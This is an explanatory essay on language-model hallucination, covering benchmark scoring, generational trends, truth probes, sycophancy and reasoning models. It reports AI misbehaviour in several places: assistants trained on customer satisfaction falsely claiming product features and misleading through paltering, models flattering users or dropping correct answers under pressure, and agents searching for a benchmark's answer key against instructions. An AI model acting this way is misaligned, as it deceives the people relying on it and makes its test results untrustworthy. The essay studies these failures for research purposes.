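| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For every model, the check removed far more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

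Stating the penalty also helped without the check. When the instructions set a threshold of 50%, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. These models could therefore adjust somewhat to the stakes, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, once the instructions state the scoring, the check improves scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because they used a different check there, which picks the better of two answers and never declines, so it could hardly lower accuracy as the original check did. Even when a one-point penalty was not announced, the original check raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the experiment supports using penalties more clearly than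 it supports announcing them.

### "Mathematically inevitable"

Much of the press took the preprint to prove that hallucinations will never go away. Computerworld's headline was "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", which IIT Library's guide for students cites in *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) repeated the claim, and Live Science's essay on the preprint, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, also used the phrase "mathematically inevitable". The reading lasted into 2026, when Storchan's *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* told French readers that OpenAI had declared hallucinations inherent to the statistical architecture of language models.

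The preprint has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. OpenAI's blog post calls the inevitability of hallucinations a common misconception and replies, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The team's example is a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues accept that, by the theorem, any model that makes no errors must have a large δ. They write that a model should be poorly calibrated in this sense once developers have finished training it.

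According to FlowingData, Computerworld reported that three mathematical factors make hallucinations inevitable: facts that appear rarely in training data, models that cannot represent a task, and problems too hard for any computer. The preprint describes all three as causes of error, but none of them forces a model to answer. A model that cannot decrypt a message can answer "I don't know," which the team counts as a valid reply to that request.

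The headlines have some basis. The team says that pretraining leads to errors, and that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. But the headlines wrongly imply that a model must give a false answer to a question it cannot answer.

### Objections and replies

Users may not want a remedy that makes models say "I don't know". The Live Science essay calls the problem possibly unfixable "as far as consumers are concerned", and Kate Soule, who manages products for IBM's Granite models, told IBM that a model which declines everything is not very useful either. The team would reply that the threshold can vary with the stakes. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro with the check declined 30% of the questions, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones per hundred questions. People would notice that, but SimpleQA is deliberately hard,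 and a model would decline much less often on everyday questions. How many users would leave is a commercial question outside the scope of the theory.

Estimating confidence also takes computing time. The consistency check requires roughly three calls to the model instead of one, two for full answers and one for a judgement. OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. Its example is a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline to answer. This is less convincing for a model with some knowledge of Māori, which has to estimate its own confidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. A better reply is that a model can learn to decline in a single pass. Without any consistency check, GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered. When instructed to guess, it left only 1.5% unanswered, and its error rate rose from 21% to 77%.

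The hardest objection is that most answers are not short. The team's framework counts a biography as an error if it contains one falsehood. A biography with thirty independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has about a 55% chance of passing. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should therefore decline to write it, which is absurd. The team acknowledges that it would be natural to count degrees of error, and that a model can hedge or omit details instead of refusing. It suggests that a model should give the most useful response that meets the confidence threshold, which for the biography means dropping the least certain claims. That seems the right aim, but the proposed rule doesn't measure usefulness. A grader would have to decide how much each omitted detail mattered, and the simple penalty was meant to avoid such judgements.

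Users also rarely state a threshold, so a model might follow the instruction perfectly in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated penalties are closer to real use in this respect.

The case that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist rests mostly on an argument about incentives. The experiment shows that a useful safeguard would lower a model's accuracy score, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened under the old scoring. Developers can train a model against any score they like, regardless of what leaderboards use. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a developer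 to attribute so much of the problem to public benchmarks.

### What test designers have done since

The clearest changes since the preprint have been new tests rather than new scoring for the old ones. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months later, reports a net score, as does Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Results of this kind now make headlines. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) led with the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rather than its accuracy. In December 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The exam tests consistency, not whether models decline to answer when unsure.

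The team had argued that adding tests would not be enough while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. The *Nature* version repeats the recommendation and reviews the same ten benchmarks as the preprint. If the view is right, re-scoring those benchmarks should lead developers to release models that make fewer errors at the same level of knowledge. Benchmark scoring was a smaller obstacle than the team supposed if error rates keep falling just as fast without re-scoring.

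## The view that the problem is shrinking with each generation

On this view, developers are steadily reducing hallucination, and people who distrust chatbots are often remembering models that have since been replaced. OpenAI claimed "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In May 2026 it claimed "significant improvements in factuality across the board" for ChatGPT's new default model, according to aiflow's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT's new default model hallucinates way less* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that models may hallucinate less than people do, though in more surprising ways.

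The problem has not shrunk with every generation. OpenAI's o3 invented more facts about people than its predecessor did on PersonQA, a test the company built. The more serious version of the view is that the problem shrinks over several releases.

### Errors on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. The models answered with web browsing on. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors.

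The table shows results from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart OpenAI published with the system card. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
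| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

On these figures, o3 made about one false claim per answer and gpt-5-thinking about one in every three answers. The newer model also made slightly fewer correct claims, with a drop of 0.5 per answer compared with a drop of 0.8 in false claims. The result was less favourable for gpt-5-main, which made 0.9 fewer correct claims per answer than its predecessor and only 0.4 fewer false ones. Some of the fall in its share of bad answers therefore probably comes from making fewer claims overall.

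The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, an enthusiastic newsletter post, mixed up two measures. It put GPT-5's hallucination rate 26% below GPT-4o's and gave the rates as 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. The 26% drop was in the rate per claim, but the 11.6% and 20.6% were rates per answer, which fell by 44%.

Private conversations are a better test of how often ChatGPT misleads its ordinary users than a set of deliberately hard questions. They also have no published answer key, whereas a model with web access can look for the answers to a published benchmark. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes a test of about 9,000 scientific questions whose reference answers come from Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. The AI agents searched for those reviews even though they had been instructed not to.

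On the other hand, OpenAI chose the prompts, ran the models and supplied the grader, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The people who checked the grader's work judged only the claims it had extracted, so their 75% agreement with it does not cover false statements it failed to extract. If the grader misses the same proportion of errors for every model, the comparison between models still holds, but all the reported error rates are too low.

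### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI also tested long answers on public sets of prompts. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, reports that on FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, gpt-5-thinking got 1.0% of its claims wrong with browsing on, compared with 5.7% for o3. o3 graded these answers, so if it graded its own more leniently, GPT-5's true lead was larger. On HealthBench, a medical test, the rates were 1.6% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 12.9% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-4o.

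Web search does not explain this improvement. With browsing off, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on the long-answer tests. On SimpleQA, where each question requires a specific fact, the error rate fell much less and accuracy rose by only one point, to 55%. The most likely explanation is that gpt-5-thinking had learned few obscure facts that o3 had not, but was better at selecting which facts to include in its answers.

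Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, called OpenAI's progress "small steps that are good" in Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025), but complained that GPT did not answer "I don't know" often enough.

A year later OpenAI reported a different test. The hallucination chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single entry, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and in October its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed the same test for two more models. Flagged cases are good for checking whether a known fault is gone, but they are not typical conversations. Users flag the mistakes they notice, and they may miss an invented date that looks right.

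Flagged cases can also exaggerate progress. Model output is partly random, so a model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time. An unchanged model would probably do better on the flagged cases the second time, so a fair comparison requires running the old model on them again alongside the new one.

Elbadil's Arabic news report *جدل GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% in internal tests, compared with 12.2% for the previous model. It adds that OpenAI changed the published 4.2% to 2.0% and later reversed the change. The report does not identify the test, so these figures need confirmation. Even if they are right, they do not continue the GPT-5 series. A change of test could fully account for the nearly threefold difference between gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% and the 12.2% given for Astra's predecessor.

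Comparing companies is also hard, because neither Claude Opus 4.6's net score nor Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience can be converted into the share of claims each model gets wrong in ordinary conversations.

### Fifty findings, tested again

Outside researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the model. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues did this by asking ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. According to SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing*, the free version was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, when it ran on GPT-5 mini.

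The gain of three and a half points is small, but the test was poor at detecting progress. ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses. Its overall score was possible only if at least 72% of the hypotheses were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much. Both versions did badly on this task, and GPT-5 mini was not the best model of its generation.

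In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University ran a much broader retest of 50 widely cited findings about language models, published between late 2022 and late 2025. They repeated each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if the value is 0.2 or less.

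By this standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired findings include miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long inputs and inventing references. Inventing software package names and hallucinating in niche subjects had only weakened. A finding can count as expired even if the effect remains strong in some models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all of them.

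*Nature* covered the retest in November 2026. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises that article, reports that the flaws that disappeared had lasted about 16 months on average. One of them, overcomplicating simple sums, disappeared within about six weeks of the paper that described it. The average leaves out the 28 findings that still held in the retest, so it doesn't show how long a newly reported flaw can be expected to last. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that about 60% of flaws were still visible two years after publication.

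Queen and Zou published the analysis on their own web page, without peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) defends this, arguing that months of review would probably have made the results out of date. He points to a *PLOS One* paper of April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Speed matters here, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared two weeks after the retest, for models that the retest does not cover. Still, the verdicts depend on which 50 findings the researchers chose and how they fitted the trends, and reviewers would have examined both.

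A bigger worry is that the old prompts were public, so newer models may have trained on them or on articles discussing them. Models famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and a model that has read the answer many times can give it without counting. Developers also have the most reason to fix the flaws that critics repeat most often. The retest therefore probably overstates how fast flaws disappear. A better check would use new questions of the same kind, such as counting letters in words that nobody has discussed. Hu and colleagues' car-wash questions were new in this way, and every model tested still got some of them wrong.

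### Invented references

Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for the improvement in references, since a literature review has no single correct answer. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Turner reads the results as showing a rate at or near zero for the leading models. That is stronger evidence than the label "expired" alone, which would still allow a fifth of the original effect, or about 11% fake references.

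Tests of earlier models gave much worse results. In a September 2025 article that Human Progress excerpted, *Nature* reported that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong and fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o. Researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities had 13 models generate about 375,000 citations in 40 areas of computer science. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, 51% of GPT-5's citations and 22% of Claude 4's were fake. Across the models, almost 99% of generated citations dated 2025 were fake.

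These results do not contradict the retest, which used models from a year or more later. A short review of a familiar topic can rely on famous works, but the results suggest that the problem may last longest when users ask for the latest papers in a narrow field. Those papers may have been published after the model's training ended, and without search, the model could then only decline or guess.

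Total errors can also rise even if models' error rates fall. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more researchers use language models, including old ones. The rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

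### Flattery and pressure

Three tendencies grew stronger in the retest. Models favoured their own text more when judging, were worse at picking numbers evenly at random, and matched their praise more closely to the user's preferences. The last is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user who says she likes an argument may get a more favourable assessment of it than it deserves.

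OpenAI had reported the opposite trend. In early tests on live traffic, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. That compares only two models, and GPT-4o was a weak baseline because OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it in spring 2025 for sycophancy. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as part of the reward. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The retest covers more models and was not done by a developer, so it is better evidence about the general trend, but only for the kind of praise it tested.

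Queen and Zou also found that models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged. Two weeks later, UNESCO and University College London presented a report with findings that appear to conflict with this. Its researchers got correct answers about climate from 15 models and then kept objecting to those answers. Every model eventually accepted a false claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026).

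Both findings can be true. If a model gives in to 5% of challenges, and each challenge is independent, it will give in at least once in ten challenges about 40% of the time. Over enough conversations, it is almost certain to give in at least once. Such a model would score well on a test that measures how often a single challenge succeeds, but would still fail a test that requires it never to give in.

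### Fewer errors than people?

Amodei's comparison of models with people needs different evidence, because all these tests compare models with other models. A fair test would give people and models the same questions, the same access to search and the same freedom to decline. The choice of questions could decide the result. Most people could answer very few obscure questions like those in SimpleQA, but many would admit that they didn't know. Someone who answered five of a hundred questions and got two of those wrong would have an error rate of 2%, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking, but would be much less useful. Amodei's claim is more plausible for everyday topics, where people often repeat things they half remember.

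If models' errors are more surprising, as he said, a lower error rate would also achieve less. People who can describe a court ruling in detail have usually read it, so readers reasonably take detail as a sign of knowledge, but a model can supply the same detail for a ruling that never happened. Suppose a colleague makes ten errors in a hundred statements and readers catch eight, while a model makes five and readers catch one. Readers would be left with four false beliefs from the model and two from the colleague, even though the model made half as many errors.

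## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, object to the word "hallucination". In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) they argue that a language model produces true and false statements in the same way, without regard to which is which. If they are right, a model that made fewer errors would still be indifferent to truth.

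The term "bullshit" comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to attend to the truth because he wants his hearer to believe something else, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. His remark may be true, but he misleads his audience by posing as someone reporting what he knows about the town. Frankfurt describes this deception in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

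Some of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet that last condition. An advertiser who links cigarettes with brave cowboys doesn't really pretend to believe in the link. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from its design, which is to produce likely and convincing text. True sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT will produce them more often than chance, as a good human bullshitter does. They are more tentative about whether it also produces hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and if that function amounts to an intention,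 it aims to pass for someone with beliefs of its own.

Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because a person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, while a language model perceives nothing. They also point out that a model produces invented references by the same procedure as real ones, so nothing has malfunctioned. They argue that the word suggests a poor remedy, connecting the model to real sources, though their evidence that this fails comes from chatbots of 2023. The objection about perception is fair, but it concerns the metaphor, so someone who defines hallucination as unsupported content can accept it and keep the word.

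### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Several critics reply that indifference is itself a state of mind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that isn't an agent. Fisher adds that a thing without intentions may not say anything, just as wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without anyone asking for quiet.

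The first half of the dilemma also applies to too many cases. An automated voice at a railway station has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths, but it would be odd to call its announcements bullshit if they come from a reliable signalling system. Whether the term fits seems to depend on how a system produces its sentences.

Fisher builds her own definition on this idea. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers. A month later it replied to the same prompt that it knew of no such incident. She suggests that ChatGPT may have begun to check its answers, but two replies are weak evidence because a model's output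 varies from one attempt to the next.

On her definition, a model that consults a database or search engine can stop bullshitting even if the source is poor and the answer false. The charge therefore applies to particular systems, and the definition separates bullshitting from being wrong more clearly than the dilemma does. But the standard is easy to meet, since a chatbot that searched the web and repeated the first thing it found would not be bullshitting.

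Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that such replies do not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. He uses theories of artefact function to argue that their critique is incoherent, and he considers the rhetoric counterproductive in education. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, treats calling bullshit on a chatbot as sometimes a good idea and sometimes not.

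### Whether training selects for truth

A stronger objection concerns what language models aim at, rather than whether they can have aims. Hicks and colleagues suggest that a selection process can give ChatGPT something like an intention to seem human. But if selection can produce such an intention, selecting models for correct answers should give them something like an aim at truth. Developers do reward correct answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

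*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues the opposite about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers using people's preferences between them. It says that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, which leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". This is overstated, because people also mark an answer down when they notice that it is wrong. A blog post, *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, is more accurate when it describes the training as favouring answers that are factual "according to human judgment".

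People's ratings of answers match the truth only where they can check it. Someone rating a pancake recipe will probably notice if it leaves out the flour, but someone rating a summary of Portuguese tax law may be able to judge only its tone. Training on such ratings should therefore produce models that are careful in some areas and merely persuasive in others. If so, the description "indifferent to truth" can't be right or wrong for a model as a whole.

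### Reading truth from a model's activations

Hicks and colleagues' description would fit language models less well if the models kept track of truth internally. To look for such tracking, researchers use the long lists of numbers, called activations, that each layer of a model's network produces as it processes a sentence. They collect activations for statements known to be true or false, train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart, and test it on statements it has not seen.

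In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The statements were simple ones about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, which of two numbers is larger, and similar subjects. One probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction, then classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. In the larger models, probes trained on one subject often worked on another. Marks and Tegmark also shifted the activations along this direction while the model was classifying a statement, and could make it label false statements as true and true ones as false, which shows that the model was using the signal, at least for that task.

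In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann retested two earlier kinds of probe and found that they did not generalize reliably to sentences containing "not". A probe might have learned only to associate Paris with France, which would not help it classify "Paris is not in France" as false.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth shows up along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence is negated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

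t·g + t·s·h

where g and h are the two directions, taken here to be perpendicular. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences learns g + h. On a negated sentence it returns t(|g|² − |h|²), which has the wrong sign whenever h is longer than g. If the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds, h cancels out and the probe learns g alone. Probes built on this idea classified about 94% of simple statements correctly.

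Other failures are harder to repair. Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers and found that a probe trained on one set of questions often failed on a different kind. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using simple, uncontroversial statements. Testing probes on popular misconceptions would help separate the two. A probe that marked "people use only ten per cent of their brains" as true would be tracking common belief, unless the model had the facts wrong.

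All these experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed ones. The results make it likely that something inside a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. But Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model kept giving a wrong answer even though its activations pointed to the right one.

### Asserting what the model rates as false

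Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training on human feedback weakens the link between what a model rates as true and what it claims. They simulated a shop in which a customer asked an assistant which of three products had a certain feature. The customer saw only the prices, while the assistant also had a list of features. For the cheapest product, the list gave the feature as present, gave it as absent, or omitted it. Each condition had 1,200 scenarios.

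The researchers compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

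The middle row could reflect the kind of guessing Kalai and colleagues describe, since the assistant did not have the answer. Guessing cannot explain the last row, where the assistant had the answer on its list. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the list gave no screen type for two of the three sets. Before training, the assistant told the customer that the screen type was not listed for those two. After training, it said they could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

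Liang and colleagues measured what the model rated as true by asking it a separate multiple-choice question and taking the probability it gave to each answer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's yes-or-no claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being true. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because when a model lies consistently, its claims still depend on what it rates as true. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

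The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. That seems reasonable, but the trained model was not wholly indifferent to the truth. It still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, down from 76 points before training.

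The index also cannot score a model that says yes to everything, true or not, because the model's claims do not vary and r is undefined. This matters for the 0.987 that Liang and colleagues report for GPT-4o on a second test, which used only scenarios in which the truth was unwelcome. A completely honest model would have no score on that test either, and one that was honest apart from random lapses would score close to 1. The figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent to truth.

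Training also increased "paltering", using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shop it rose by 57.8 percentage points, and the harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. A test that counts false claims would not detect paltering. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because another language model labelled the responses, and people given the same task barely agreed with one another.

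The experiment shows that rewarding customer satisfaction can teach a model to make claims that contradict its own information when customers cannot check them. It does not show how often commercial chatbots do this. Their developers also use other rewards, and the two Llama models tested were small and are now old.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Researchers can test for the same weakness without looking inside a model by testing for sycophancy. They change what the user seems to want, keep the facts fixed and see whether the answer changes. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues used several versions of this test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one, the user mentions a wrong answer while asking the question, and the researchers measure how much accuracy falls. In another, the user asks for comments on an argument and says they like or dislike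 it, and the researchers measure how much the praise changes. In a third, the user responds to a correct answer with "Are you sure?"

The last test must be scored carefully, because a model should change its answer when it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, when challenged, abandons 8 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. Of the 18 changed answers, only the 8 that were originally right count against it, so the proper measure is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

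Anthropic's Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions in this test. Sharma and colleagues also found that, in the human preferences used in training, agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

In Queen and Zou's retest, which provides the most recent broad results, newer models gave in less when challenged but tailored their praise more to the user. One possible explanation is that developers can easily reward a model for keeping to a correct answer but have no answer key for how much praise an essay deserves. That would fit the idea that training selects for truth only where someone can check it, though the retest did not examine how developers trained the models.

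### What a truth signal would show

Frankfurt's bullshitter may know what is true, so finding a truth signal inside a model does not settle whether the model is indifferent to truth. For a system without a mind, the closest equivalent to caring about truth would be for that signal to control what the system asserts, even when a false statement would please the user more. Marks and Tegmark showed such control only when the model's task was to judge whether statements were true and a wrong answer brought no advantage.

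A more informative experiment would repeat their intervention on the shop assistant. Researchers could locate the truth signal in the model before and after it was trained to please customers, then reverse the signal for a feature that the model represents as absent. If the original model began to claim the feature and the trained model claimed it as often as before, training would have stopped the signal from affecting what the model tells customers. It would then be fair to call the trained model indifferent to truth in that setting, whether or not models have minds. If both models changed their claims, the trained model would still be using the signal, but giving it too little weight.

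## Does training models to reason make them less truthful?

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. In its own tests, both invented facts about people more often than the older o1. TechCrunch reported the figures that month, and the New York Times and New Scientist covered the subject in May. According to IEEE ComSoc, the Times also described rising error rates in reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek, based partly on Vectara's test of news summaries. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

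### What PersonQA showed

The results about people come from PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The table's system card results are quoted from Willison's blog post about the card, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Its earlier results, for two models without reasoning training, come from Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. The last column is calculated.

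| Model | Reasoning model? | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | – | 30% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | – | 19% | – |
| o1 | Yes | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | Yes (small) | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The remainder is probably the share of questions that each model declined to answer. If so, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's remark that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". When o3 did answer, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 75% for o1, which would be expected if o3 attempted questions that were too hard for o1. Someone would still prefer o3 if they consider a wrong answer less than about 0.7 times as bad as a right answer is good.

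The press compared o3 with o1, which is also a reasoning model. o1 had the lowest hallucination rate of the five models, below both models without reasoning training. So PersonQA shows that something made o3 worse than o1, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand what. The o4-mini result is even weaker evidence about reasoning, since smaller models know less and OpenAI expected it to do worse. Willison noted that OpenAI had shared few details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

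The Times also gave error rates on SimpleQA of 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. OpenAI later reported 46% for o3, which would narrow its gap with o1 from seven points to two, so SimpleQA adds little to the case that training models to reason makes them less truthful.

Later results make it unlikely that training models to reason always makes them less truthful. In OpenAI's test on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, o3's claims contained errors about as often as GPT-4o's. Claims by o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, which is also a reasoning model, contained errors only about a third as often. OpenAI was therefore able to train a later reasoning model without repeating whatever went wrong with o3.

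### Models before and after reasoning training

It is better to compare a reasoning model with the model its developers started from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, did this for 12 pairs of mostly open models. They tested the models on SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA (17,944 questions), with no documents to consult.

Some developers of these reasoning models first trained the model to imitate worked examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Others used only one of the two stages. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and given in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

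| Reasoning training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.8 (+0.6 to +4.7) | +2.8 (+2.2 to +4.0) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −2.1 (−3.8 to +0.6) | −18.5 (−29.9 to −5.6) |
| Worked examples only | 5 | −2.6 (−5.0 to +0.1) | −4.0 (−16.0 to +1.7) |

All four models that went through both stages improved on both tests. The smallest gains on SimpleQA could be due to chance, since 0.6 points is about 26 questions, but the gains on TriviaQA are too large to be explained that way.

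Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 but also wrong twice as often, so o3, whose results first prompted the concern, would count as an improvement by the measure in the table. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, but it may have done so by guessing more.

The models trained by the three methods also differed in their data, rewards and developers. Those with both stages were mostly flagship products, while research teams built the ones with reinforcement learning alone, often as experiments. One of the four favourable pairs, Qwen3-32B, compares the same trained model with its reasoning switched on and off, rather than a model before and after reasoning training.

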